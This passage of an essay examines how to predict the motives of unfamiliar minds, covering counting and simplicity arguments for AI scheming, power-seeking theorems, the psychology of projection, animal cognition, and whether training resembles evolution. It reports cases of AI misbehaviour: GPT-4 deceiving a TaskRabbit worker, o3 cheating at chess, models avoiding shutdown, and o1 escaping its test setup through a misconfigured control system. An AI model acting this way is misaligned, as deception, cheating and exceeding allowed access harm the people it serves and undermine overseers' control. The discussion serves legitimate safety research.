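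Another reader asked what counting adds once some possibilities have more weight than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The same reader described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The system learned to go right and ignored the coin when someone moved it. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted the new training data, but the system learned to go for the coin. So the system could learn a wrong goal, but the number of possible wrong goals didn't indicate how hard the problem would be to fix.

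*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that the problem is the same whatever we count, because "random" has no definite meaning until we describe the process that does the choosing. One critic replied in the comments that friendly goals make up a tiny part of almost any space of possible minds, unless someone builds in specific information to favour them. The author answered that, of all the sets of DNA that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, only a minute fraction would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. A result that is rare among the possibilities can still be common if the process selects for it, and the author thinks we don't know how hard it is to make training select for friendly goals.

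The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but would rather leave the probability vague than say 50%. The critic proposed an imaginary bet that would pay the author a billion dollars if a superintelligent AI spared everyone and lose the author a cent if it did not. Accepting the bet would imply at least a rough probability. Someone who has to act can't leave the probability completely open, though accepting a bet this lopsided requires only the belief that survival isn't almost impossible.

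### Are there goals to count?

Belrose and Pope also question whether an AI has a goal in the sense that the argument needs. What they call goal realism holds that a goal is a distinct part of the system that explains what it does. Goal reductionism holds that the system has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is only a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They favour reductionism. If they are right, even someone who accepts Huemer's proposal can't spread the probability evenly over goals, because behaviour would explain goals and not the other way round.

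Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planning system. A language model proposes several operation plans, a second program scores each by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Its explicit internal objective is to minimise that score. They expect the system to find plans that exploit quirks of the scoring program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery, even if it could choose among vastly more plans. We would therefore learn little about what the system does from knowing its explicit objective.

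Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. He buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there and has worked out that the ticket will get him there. An AI that planned this way would have goals in as strong a sense as he does. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a loose sense.

The hospital example shows that an internal objective doesn't have to produce flexible, long-term planning, but not that it never could. Even if goals are only summaries, we can still ask whether a model is disposed to behave well in training and badly once it has the chance, and that disposition would matter whatever we called its cause. Reductionism does undermine the practice of listing possible goals, imagining each one inserted into the same planning machinery, and counting how many would lead to scheming.

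### Giving simpler motives more weight

An estimator can give more weight to candidate motives with shorter descriptions, rather than weighting them all equally. In the usual version, a candidate's prior halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that specifies it. A motive that takes 13 bits to describe would be an eighth as probable as one that takes 10. This allows for infinitely many candidates, since their probabilities can shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total.

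The length of a motive's description depends on the language. Suppose a language based on physics describes "make as much hydrogen as possible" in 10 bits and "be honest" in 40. The hydrogen motive is then about a billion times as probable. In a language that grew out of human conversation, honesty might take 10 bits and hydrogen 15, which makes honesty 32 times as probable. Computer scientists often set this problem aside because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. Carlsmith points out that it isn't clear when that number is small enough to ignore. An extra 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. To choose a language for an alien mind, we would have to guess which concepts come easily to it, and that is part of what we are trying to find out.

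People sometimes avoid choosing a language by calling a hypothesis simple when they mean it is probable. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because fewer people fit the second description. But we need to know the probabilities to judge this kind of simplicity, so it can't be a reason for them. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint about arguments that schemers are simpler.

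The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne also appeals to simplicity. He argues that a God of unlimited power and knowledge is a simple hypothesis, because any particular limit would need an explanation. But Law's evil god also has no such limits. To favour the good god, Swinburne needs his further claim that a perfectly free being who knew all the moral truths would act on them. Simplicity alone does not support that claim.

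For trained models, the simplicity argument is that a schemer can have any of a huge range of goals, so training can give it a very simple one, while a non-schemer needs a goal that matches the task. Carlsmith thinks schemers probably do have an advantage here, but a very small one. A capable model has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so the only extra information it needs is which concept to use as its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a more complicated goal needs at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

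Those 50 bits are trivial if simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for earning reward. But under a prior that halves a model's probability with each extra bit, they would change the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion. So this version of the argument depends mainly on whether training behaves like such a prior. Carlsmith cites some experimental evidence that randomly chosen parameters tend to produce simple functions, but he doesn't assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.

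A preference for simple functions also needn't extend to goals. Many patterns in the world are simple, so a network that favours simple patterns will make better predictions. But unless there are moral truths of the right kind, there is no true goal for a model to discover, so this reason for favouring simplicity doesn't apply to its goals.

The argument also has the odd implication that if training strongly favoured simple goals and nothing else mattered, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, which never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and thinks a schemer would more plausibly want something related to its training, such as gold for all time. If training does make certain concepts easier to adopt as goals, those concepts should also include coins and reward, which are what non-schemers want. A model trained on human writing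 may also pick up human motives, even if they take longer to describe. And we can't tell from a short description whether odd behaviour comes from an odd goal or from mistakes in pursuing an ordinary one.

### When many motives lead to the same behaviour

Counting motives may work better for predicting a disposition than for identifying a motive. Lane's account of hidden aliens already relied on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means, such as self-preservation and resources, serve many different final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of part of that thesis.

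In this model, an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. Its reward function specifies how much each state is worth and represents its final motive. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a switch that turns it off for good. The right path leads to a room with three doors, which open onto a library, a garden and a workshop. The agent must stay forever in whichever it chooses, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four endings. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so going left is best in 6 cases and going right is best in the other 18.

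The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping its reward for being switched off with its reward for the library makes going right best. Swapping with the garden or the workshop does the same, so every reward function that makes going left best has three counterparts that make going right best. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments in which the options after one action include a copy of the options after another. This often holds when an agent can be shut down or destroyed, because being off leaves it with only one option.

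They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging the best result available to the agent over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for an agent that has been switched off and 3/4 for one in the room with three doors. An agent that goes right is therefore seeking power in this sense, even though power isn't part of any of the reward functions.

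To turn this into a prediction about a real agent, we need a prior over its motives. If all 24 reward functions are equally probable, the agent goes right with probability 3/4. But if its developers have successfully trained it to prefer being switched off when asked, it will go left, and the other reward functions are irrelevant. The count also depends on how we divide the outcomes. If an agent cares only about whether it is on or off, it has two endings to compare, so the count is one for each direction.

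Real systems don't follow optimal policies either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work extended the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn internal goals. It also cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in games took the most power-seeking actions. This fits the theory, but games often reward gaining power directly, so it is weak evidence about agents with other goals.

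The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis and found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. But he found no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies he did find give at most weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad has also argued that theorems about power-seeking fall well short of showing that AI systems would try to disempower humanity.

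A small change to the fork shows how much more often it helps to keep options open than to take them from others. Suppose there are three more doors on the right, guarded by people, making seven possible endings. The agent's favourite ending is being switched off in 1/7 of the possible rankings, behind an open door in 3/7 and behind a guarded door in 3/7. Going right is now best in 6/7 of the rankings. But fighting the guards can help only in the 3/7 where the favourite is behind a guarded door, and if the agent might lose, in some of those it would do better to settle for an open door.

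The count would change again if the agent wanted as much of something as possible. More space and energy would then help with nearly any goal, and most such agents would gain from taking what the guards were protecting if they could do it safely. So whether most motives favour conquest depends on how many of them can be satisfied with what is already available, which the theorem doesn't determine.

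## Using humans and animals as evidence about other minds

Counting possible motives makes no use of what we know about existing minds. We have plenty of evidence about human motives and some about animal motives. Caballero, for example, used the wars of the last century to estimate the danger of alien invasion. How much this evidence helps depends on how closely the unfamiliar mind resembles the known ones. Psychologists have studied the simplest version of this problem, in which people use their own choices to guess what others would choose.

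### Oneself as a sample of one

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The students could refuse without losing course credit. After deciding, each student estimated how many others would agree to wear it.

| Message on the board | Students who agreed | Average estimate by those who agreed | Average estimate by those who refused |
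|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |

Averaged over the two messages, the students who agreed expected 62% of students to agree, and those who refused expected 33%. Ross and colleagues found similar gaps when other students only imagined the request, and on 32 of 34 questions about habits, traits and expectations. For example, students who thought someone would discover extraterrestrial life by 2000 believed this view was more common among students than the doubters did.

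The students in the sandwich-board experiment also rated the character of one person who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had supposedly refused. Students who had themselves refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. People seem to look for a special disposition mainly when they would not have chosen the behaviour themselves. When an unfamiliar mind does something a human would also have done, people may therefore not ask why, although its reasons could be quite different.

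Ross and colleagues called the consensus false because two groups whose average estimates differ can't both be right about the same population. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that both groups could still be reasoning correctly. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his argument with an urn of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the urn than someone who has drawn a red one. A person's own choice is also a draw from a population, so it should affect their estimate in the same way.

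Suppose every proportion of blue chips is equally probable beforehand. The chance of drawing a blue chip is the proportion *p*, so after one blue draw the probability density is proportional to *p*, which makes it 2*p*. The chance that the next chip is blue is the average of *p* under this density, which is the integral of 2*p*² from 0 to 1, or 2/3. Laplace's rule gives the same answer, (1 + 1)/(1 + 2). After one red chip instead, the chance of blue is 1/3. These figures are close to the 62% and 33% in the sandwich-board experiment. Dawes (1999) complained that even some psychology professors accept that we can use frequencies to learn about individuals but miss that we can also use individuals to estimate frequencies.

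The argument shows that some projection is reasonable, but students know much more about other students than about the urn, and the more they know, the less their own choice should matter. Krueger and Clement asked 222 students to estimate how many people had agreed in the original experiment, then told them about one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. At the start, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After hearing about twenty people who had all agreed, they still gave estimates 15 points higher. One answer among about twenty should make a difference of less than 5 points, so the students gave their own choice too much weight. By contrast, when other students did the urn task, three quarters of them still said 50% after drawing a blue chip, which gave that chip too little weight.

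People don't always give their own choices too much weight when estimating those of others. Engelmann and Strobel (2000), in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*, paid people for accurate estimates and showed them what some of the others had chosen. The effect disappeared, and on the whole people gave their own choices too little weight. In *The False Consensus Effect* (2004), they found that it returned when people had to make a small effort to retrieve the information. Someone estimating alien motives has no such information to retrieve.

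People also project more onto some groups than others. Krueger and Clement describe earlier work in which people overestimated how many members of their own sex shared their answers, but not how many members of the other sex did. If group membership can limit projection in this way, how much people project onto an unfamiliar mind should depend heavily on whether they see it as one of their own kind.

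### Extending the sum to strangers

The figure of 2/3 applies only if we and the stranger come from the same population. When we aren't sure of that, we need another weighted sum:

P(stranger has the motive) = P(same class) × P(motive given same class) + P(different class) × P(motive given different class)

Suppose we care about the suffering of outsiders and want to know whether a newly discovered civilization does too. We think there is a 10% chance that it belongs to the same class of minds as we do. Humanity is the only known member of that class, so the probability of the motive within it is 2/3. Outside the class, we put the probability at 5%. The overall probability is about 11% (0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 0.05).

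The term for our own class accounts for more than half of this total, although it has only a tenth of the weight. In the next table, we change one assumption at a time.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| We know 100 members of our class, and all have the motive | 14% |
| 1% chance of the same class | 6% |
| 50% chance of the same class | 36% |
| 90% chance of the same class | 61% |

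Learning more about minds like ours can hardly change the estimate, but changing the probability that the civilization is like us moves it from 6% to 61%. McGrew's use of human frequencies to judge a designer depends on this same probability. Replacing the 5% with 50% would also raise the original estimate to 52%. If the 5% comes from dividing the probability equally among twenty possible motives, it has all the problems of counting motives.

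All humans together count as only one case of a class such as "species that build radio telescopes", because they share the same evolutionary history. That case is also not randomly chosen, since only a fairly curious species would wonder about alien motives. Our curiosity is therefore poor evidence that curiosity is common among intelligent species. Whether our kindness is similarly poor evidence depends on whether it comes from something peculiar to human history.

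### Which class does the stranger belong to?

A mind belongs to many classes, as the logician John Venn pointed out about individuals in general in 1866. Aliens who arrived in the solar system would be technologically superior newcomers, like the Europeans who reached the Americas. They would also be explorers studying life in a remote place, like the scientists who watch penguins in Antarctica. Both descriptions would be true, but technologically superior newcomers have a terrible record of treating those they find, while explorers who come to study life have a fairly good one.

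Suppose 80% of cases in the colonial class and 10% of cases in the scientific class ended in serious harm (both figures are invented). An estimator who weights the classes equally gets 45%. One who puts 90% of the weight on the colonial class gets 73%, and one who puts 90% on the scientific class gets 17%. The last two can reach the answers they prefer without misstating either frequency, and both can point to real resemblances to justify their weights.

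A narrower class doesn't solve the problem. "Beings who have crossed interstellar space to reach an inhabited planet" would fit perfectly, but we know of no other members. Colonists did much of their harm because they wanted land and labour, so the colonial record is most relevant if the aliens want similar things, which is what the estimator is trying to find out. Someone who puts the aliens in the colonial class because they seem likely to want land, then cites the colonial record as evidence of their greed, has counted the same guess twice.

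### Why people expect other minds to be human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that isn't human. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors make it stronger or weaker. First, people know far more about humans than about other agents, so they draw on that knowledge first and may only partly correct for it. Second, people want to understand and predict what is around them. Third, people want company, so those who lack human contact are more likely to see human characteristics in nonhuman things.

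Knowledge is the only one of the three factors that doesn't involve a wish. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the wish to predict in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They found, for example, that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to describe them as having minds of their own. Epley and colleagues (2008) reported that people led to expect a lonely future expressed more belief in supernatural beings than people led to expect plenty of company. These experiments support the idea that such wishes make people see minds in things, but they provide less evidence about which motives people then attribute to those minds.

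The human motives we project onto nonhumans can be unpleasant. The examples in *Social Cognition Unbound* (Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo, 2010) include wrathful gods and selfish genes. The biologists who expected predators to limit their breeding may have made the same mistake by assuming a kinder motive. If the theory is right, the problem is worst where we most need to avoid it, because we are most tempted to treat a mind as human when we find it hardest to predict.

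### When the other mind is human

Even a human stranger can be hard to predict. Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that foreign leaders see a situation as one's own side would. A well-known example is the American estimate of Soviet intentions in Cuba in September 1962, made after shipments of military supplies to the island rose steeply.

The intelligence agencies' main judgment, quoted by the educational website Alpha History, was that the Soviet Union valued Cuba mainly for its political advantages, and was therefore arming the island mainly to protect the communist government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The agencies concluded that the Soviets were unlikely to put medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missiles there (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The first missiles had already arrived when they issued this estimate on 19 September.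 An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October.

Sherman Kent headed the office that prepared the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he defended its reasoning on the grounds that the Soviet Union had not taken a comparable risk before and its leaders had good reason to expect a fierce American response. Kent thought the analysts had correctly judged what it made sense for the Soviets to do, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had badly misjudged the United States. In Kent's view, nobody could expect an estimate to foresee such a mistake.

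Kent was right that a wrong estimate can come from sound reasoning. The analysts also used the record of Soviet behaviour, which is better evidence than asking what Americans would do. They may have got much of the motive right, since Khrushchev later said he sent the missiles to protect Cuba. But people act on their beliefs as well as their motives, and the analysts seem to have assumed that Khrushchev shared their beliefs about how Washington would respond. Absher, who helped draft the estimate as a young analyst, later warned that adversaries may not take American warnings as seriously as Americans intend.

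The analysts could have allowed for a mistake without predicting one. Suppose they thought it 90% likely that Soviet leaders judged the risks as they did, and put the chance of missiles at 2% if so and 50% if not. The overall chance of missiles would then be 0.018 + 0.05, or about 7%. If they were only 60% confident that Soviet leaders shared their view of the risks, it would be about 21%. As in the calculation for strangers, most of the probability comes from the possibility that the other side thinks differently.

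Khrushchev also may not have made a mistake by his own standards. He had to withdraw the missiles, but he got a public American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. A leader who cared a lot about those results might have accepted risks that looked absurd in Washington.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, notes that Kent himself pointed out many of the traps in this kind of reasoning. Smith concludes that knowing about them is not enough to avoid them.

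### Animals and the opposite mistake

Researchers who study animals have long worried about attributing too many human qualities to them. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. His terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony put his head between the railings in one place after another until he happened to lift the latch, and then gradually learn to do it quickly. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

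The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that people can also make the opposite mistake, ruling out in advance that animals have human-like characteristics, even when they may have them. He called this anthropodenial. For example, a chimpanzee will sometimes put an arm around another that has just lost a fight. De Waal thought we should take seriously the idea that it is consoling the loser, because chimpanzees are our close relatives. If two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible.

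Morgan's followers and de Waal can therefore both appeal to parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations. Morgan's followers favor explanations that involve simpler mental processes, while de Waal favors those that require a simpler evolutionary history. Elliott Sober examined which side's default assumption parsimony supports.

Suppose humans and chimpanzees share a behaviour that their more distant relatives lack, and a certain mental state produces it in humans. If the same state produces it in chimpanzees, one evolutionary change in a common ancestor could explain both cases. If a different mechanism produces it in chimpanzees, the behaviour must have evolved twice. This favours de Waal's view that the two species share the mental state. But if a distant ancestor already behaved this way out of simple habit, chimpanzees may have kept the habit while humans evolved something more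 complicated. Each account then needs only one change, so counting changes doesn't favour either account.

Common ancestry makes it more likely that chimpanzees share a mental state humans have, but it might raise the probability only from 10% to 30%. Sober therefore rejects assuming by default either that an animal has a mental state or that it lacks one. Either assumption could be wrong, so without evidence we should leave the question open. Morgan's own position was less strict than the slogan suggests, because he allowed explanations by a higher faculty when there was independent evidence that the animal had it.

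The evolutionary argument can't be extended to gods or extraterrestrials, since as far as we know they share no ancestor with us. People can still be tempted to deny that they have minds. In 2012 Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people who expected to eat meat shortly attributed less of a mind to the animals it came from than people who expected to eat fruit did. Someone who wants to use, ignore or fight an unfamiliar being may likewise find Morgan's canon a convenient reason to attribute less of a mind to it.

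### Signing apes and scheming machines

The history of ape language research has become part of a dispute about AI. In the late 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Many researchers believed they would soon be able to talk to apes.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes how the hope that chimpanzees could learn language collapsed. The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast, working with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He then recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs instead of collecting the best examples. The recordings showed trainers prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated a request for an orange to eat. A chimpanzee could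 produce such a string by signing almost at random until it got the orange.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming has repeated some of these errors. They say a system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, a broader definition than Carlsmith's. They object to anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretations, though they don't apply every criticism to every study.

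The best-known anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is about GPT-4, a language model that reportedly deceived a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit, claiming to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out machines. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model. In another study, models played chess against a much stronger program. A model called o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, and these may just have been bad moves.

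They are most sceptical of experiments that give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let someone shut it down. It sounds alarming if the model sometimes avoids the shutdown, so they suggest comparing it with a harmless case, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If it wavers in the same way, the original result may reflect confusion over instructions rather than a wish to survive. They also compare a model to an actor, because an actor's willingness to betray friends on stage tells us little about what the actor wants.

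Part of their explanation is motivated reasoning. The ape researchers had reputations to gain and had often raised the animals like children. Many of the papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit community worried about advanced AI, whose members may be inclined to see signs of scheming. But companies that sell AI systems may prefer reassuring results, so bias is possible in both directions.

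Summerfield and colleagues also respond to several likely objections. They reject the argument that catastrophic risks justify accepting weaker evidence, because it lets the stakes influence the estimate. Another objection is that a system capable of scheming is dangerous even if it has no tendency to scheme. They agree that such a system poses some risk, but think it is a different order of risk if the system reliably follows instructions. They concede that the comparison with chimpanzees is limited because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable. The studies they review cover models released up to mid-2025, so we can't infer what later systems do from flaws in those studies.

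The comparison with ape language research is a choice of reference class, a case in which enthusiastic researchers saw too much in another kind of mind. A critic could choose Jane Goodall instead. Other scientists faulted her in the 1960s for naming chimpanzees and describing their personalities, but her view of them later became widely accepted. The case for control conditions is stronger than the analogy because it doesn't depend on which precedent is closer. Sober's point also applies here. An experiment that fails to rule out simple instruction-following leaves the possibility of scheming open, and Summerfield and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't dismissing it.

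Language models also resemble us, but for a different reason than chimpanzees do. They learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people deceiving others and seeking power. Summerfield and colleagues see this as one reason scheming is possible in principle, but it also means a model could write like a schemer just by imitating that text.

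## Reasoning from the process that produced the mind

How much we can infer from a mind's resemblance to us depends on what produced the resemblance, such as shared ancestry or training on human writing. We can therefore start with that process and ask which motives it would tend to produce, even in a kind of mind nobody has met. This approach can also provide the independent evidence about an agent's goals that Sober demands, since we can often learn how a mind came about without looking at the behaviour we want to explain.

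### The method, tried on humans

The inference has five steps:

1. Name the process, and say what makes one variant survive or multiply instead of another.
2. Ask which motives it rewards, because minds that have them do better.
3. Ask which motives it leaves free, because they make little difference to success.
4. Ask which by-products it tends to leave, meaning motives that came along with something it did reward.
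5. Check the reasoning on a case where we already know the result.

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so it rewards staying alive, eating, having sex, raising children and keeping useful allies. An observer of human evolution could have correctly predicted that people would want these things, but would have been badly wrong to predict that they would want as many descendants as possible. Donating sperm is probably the easiest way for a man to have a hundred children, yet few men are eager to do it. People want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sex and sweet food, and they still want them when contraception and sweeteners break the connection.

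So the method is better at predicting what an evolved agent will pursue as a means than what it will want for its own sake. Kindness is a difficult case. Evolutionary theory explains why people help relatives, who share their genes, and neighbours, who may return the favour. It doesn't directly predict that people will pay to protect wild animals they will never see. This concern for animals could be a by-product of caring for children and allies, or selection may have left it unconstrained because it had so little effect on reproduction.

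This check is also easier than it should be, because we know the answer. Döbler and Carbon warn that hindsight makes us overlook the accidents in our own development and see it as inevitable. A fairer test would use a process that someone started on purpose. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred silver foxes in Siberia, selecting for tameness towards people. The foxes became friendly, as we would expect from the selection, but some also had floppy ears and patchy coats. Critics have since pointed out that the founding animals came from fur farms, where some of these traits already existed. Even with records of the breeding, it is hard to say which by-products the process caused.

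### What natural selection would give an alien

Biologists can try to predict what aliens are like by extrapolating from life on Earth or by reasoning from evolutionary theory. Eyes and limbs have evolved many times on Earth. *What evolutionary theory can teach us about the appearance of aliens*, an article in The Conversation by a researcher who favours theory, points out that they may still never have evolved elsewhere. Predictions from the theory of natural selection should hold even for aliens with a different chemistry.

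Levin, Scott and colleagues (2017) argue in *Darwin's aliens* that aliens will have undergone natural selection. They also expect complex aliens to have gone through major transitions, in which separate individuals join into a larger one and stop reproducing on their own, as cells did when they formed animals. Such a transition requires something that nearly eliminates conflict between the parts. In animals, it helps that all the cells descend from one fertilised egg. We can therefore expect the parts of an alien's body to cooperate closely, but we can't infer from this how the alien treats others.

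An alien might also be a machine that other aliens designed. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that if we trace the chain of designers back far enough, we will almost certainly find one that evolved, because natural selection is the only known natural process that produces complex working parts. They argue that selection is ruthlessly competitive and produces altruism only under special conditions, so they think it plausible that aliens would share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power, unless the aliens had completely left their origins behind.

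But a species we could detect has probably met some of those conditions. Döbler and Carbon work backwards from what astronomers search for, technology visible from light years away. Its makers must have survived, must have lived somewhere that let them develop tools, and must behave in ways we can recognise. Building on that scale almost certainly takes many individuals who divide the work and pass on what they know, so the aliens we could find are likely to cooperate with at least some of their own kind.

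Döbler and Carbon consider it admissible anthropocentrism to ask what made a human trait possible and whether the same conditions would hold elsewhere, but inadmissible to assume that aliens have a trait just because we do. They add that a behaviour which worked on a planet may not work in space. Curiosity, for example, may help an animal find food without leading its descendants to travel between stars.

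None of this settles how aliens would treat us. Unless they have a long history of meeting other civilizations, natural selection has never acted on their behaviour towards beings from another planet, so their attitude to us could only be a by-product of how they treat more familiar beings. We don't know whether they would class us with rivals, prey, pets or children, and human evolution, for example, produced both hunters and people who rescue stranded whales.

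A civilization that survives its own weapons long enough to meet us need not be peaceful toward outsiders. Optimists sometimes propose this survival as a second filter, which should leave only peaceful species. It removes species that fight among themselves, but a united species with intense loyalty to its own members and no concern for outsiders would pass easily.

An argument that leaves the aliens' attitude open helps opponents of sending messages into space, who need to show only a small probability of hostility. Competition for resources is a plausible cause of hostility, which may be enough for their case. Since such an argument can't show that the probability is negligible, supporters would do better to argue that distance makes an attack impractical.

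Döbler and Carbon discuss the fear of provoking a hostile reaction from aliens and the opposite hope, that a benevolent visitor will save us. They suggest that both may help people cope with not knowing what the aliens want. That may explain why people hold these views, but a fear that began as a way of coping could still be correct.

### Does training count as evolution?

If natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, it matters whether AI systems undergo it. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that they will, because they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems differ, some succeed, and developers copy features of the successful ones into later systems. He concluded that competition would favour the most selfish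 and dominant AIs.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, yet breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks begins with a definition that includes selection by intelligent breeders and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

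Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. When they wrote, AI systems were still domesticated because people decided which ones to develop and release. Engineers also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival systems, whereas evolution mostly makes small changes and passes traits from parents to offspring.

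A domesticated system can still be dangerous, depending on what its breeders want. Some dogs are aggressive because people bred them to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing. Breeders can also select only on what they can see, so a selfish AI that understood its situation might hide its selfishness until people had released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

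That is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it rules out only one way an AI could become selfish. An AI might learn selfishness from human writing, or seek power as a means to some other goal, a possibility that Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "went feral" and began copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

Other writers argue more broadly that it is anthropomorphic to expect a desire for power in machines that did not evolve. Boudry and Friederich report this view and suggest "biomorphism" as a better name for the mistake. But their own argument supports a narrower rule. We shouldn't attribute evolved motives to an AI just because it is intelligent, but we can if the process that made it rewards those motives.

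Yudkowsky thinks training does reward at least one worrying disposition, tenacity. In a 2024 essay, he discussed a computer security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text. The program had failed to start, so o1 searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. Yudkowsky argues that this also reinforces checking, backtracking and trying another way. He expects companies to keep rewarding tenacity because an AI that gives up easily makes less money.

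This is a reasonable inference from what the process rewards, and the incident fits it. But it concerns a disposition and leaves the motive open. A tenacious assistant might persist because it wants to help, because it wants to succeed, or out of trained habit.

### What human writing adds

Developers usually train a language model first to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and then reward it for particular kinds of answers. The first stage rewards knowing how people think, including cruel and deceitful people, but a model can predict a motive without having it. The second stage only partly determines why the model gives the rewarded answers. Someone could therefore expect human motives because of the first stage, or strange ones because of the second.

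In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training will give AIs a messy set of inhuman drives that happened to earn high reward, and that a powerful AI pursuing them would be catastrophic. They often cite human evolution as a precedent, since it selected for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

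Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that the precedent differs in an important way, because our ancestors had no concept of genes and so natural selection could not have made them want to spread their genes. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are early in its development, before its developers start rewarding it for them. It could still understand honesty without caring about it, but it at least has the concept, so honesty could become one of its motives.

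Carlsmith also thinks simple methods have worked better than we should expect if AI minds were extremely alien. Models usually behave acceptably in situations somewhat different from their training. When they have misbehaved, they have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding changes to their values. Researchers have found many concepts inside models that humans can understand, though he notes that researchers are more likely to find and report concepts that make sense to them.

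He still finds it quite plausible that AI motives are strange in ways that matter, and he finds some of the reasoning that models have produced in tests creepy. He mainly disagrees with the book about what follows if they are. An image classifier can make mistakes that no human would make and still be reliable enough to use. He argues that, similarly, an AI with odd motives could be safe if it reliably refused to seize power, even if nobody would want it to run the world. This argument is about how accurate an AI's motives need to be, and it doesn't make human-like motives more probable.

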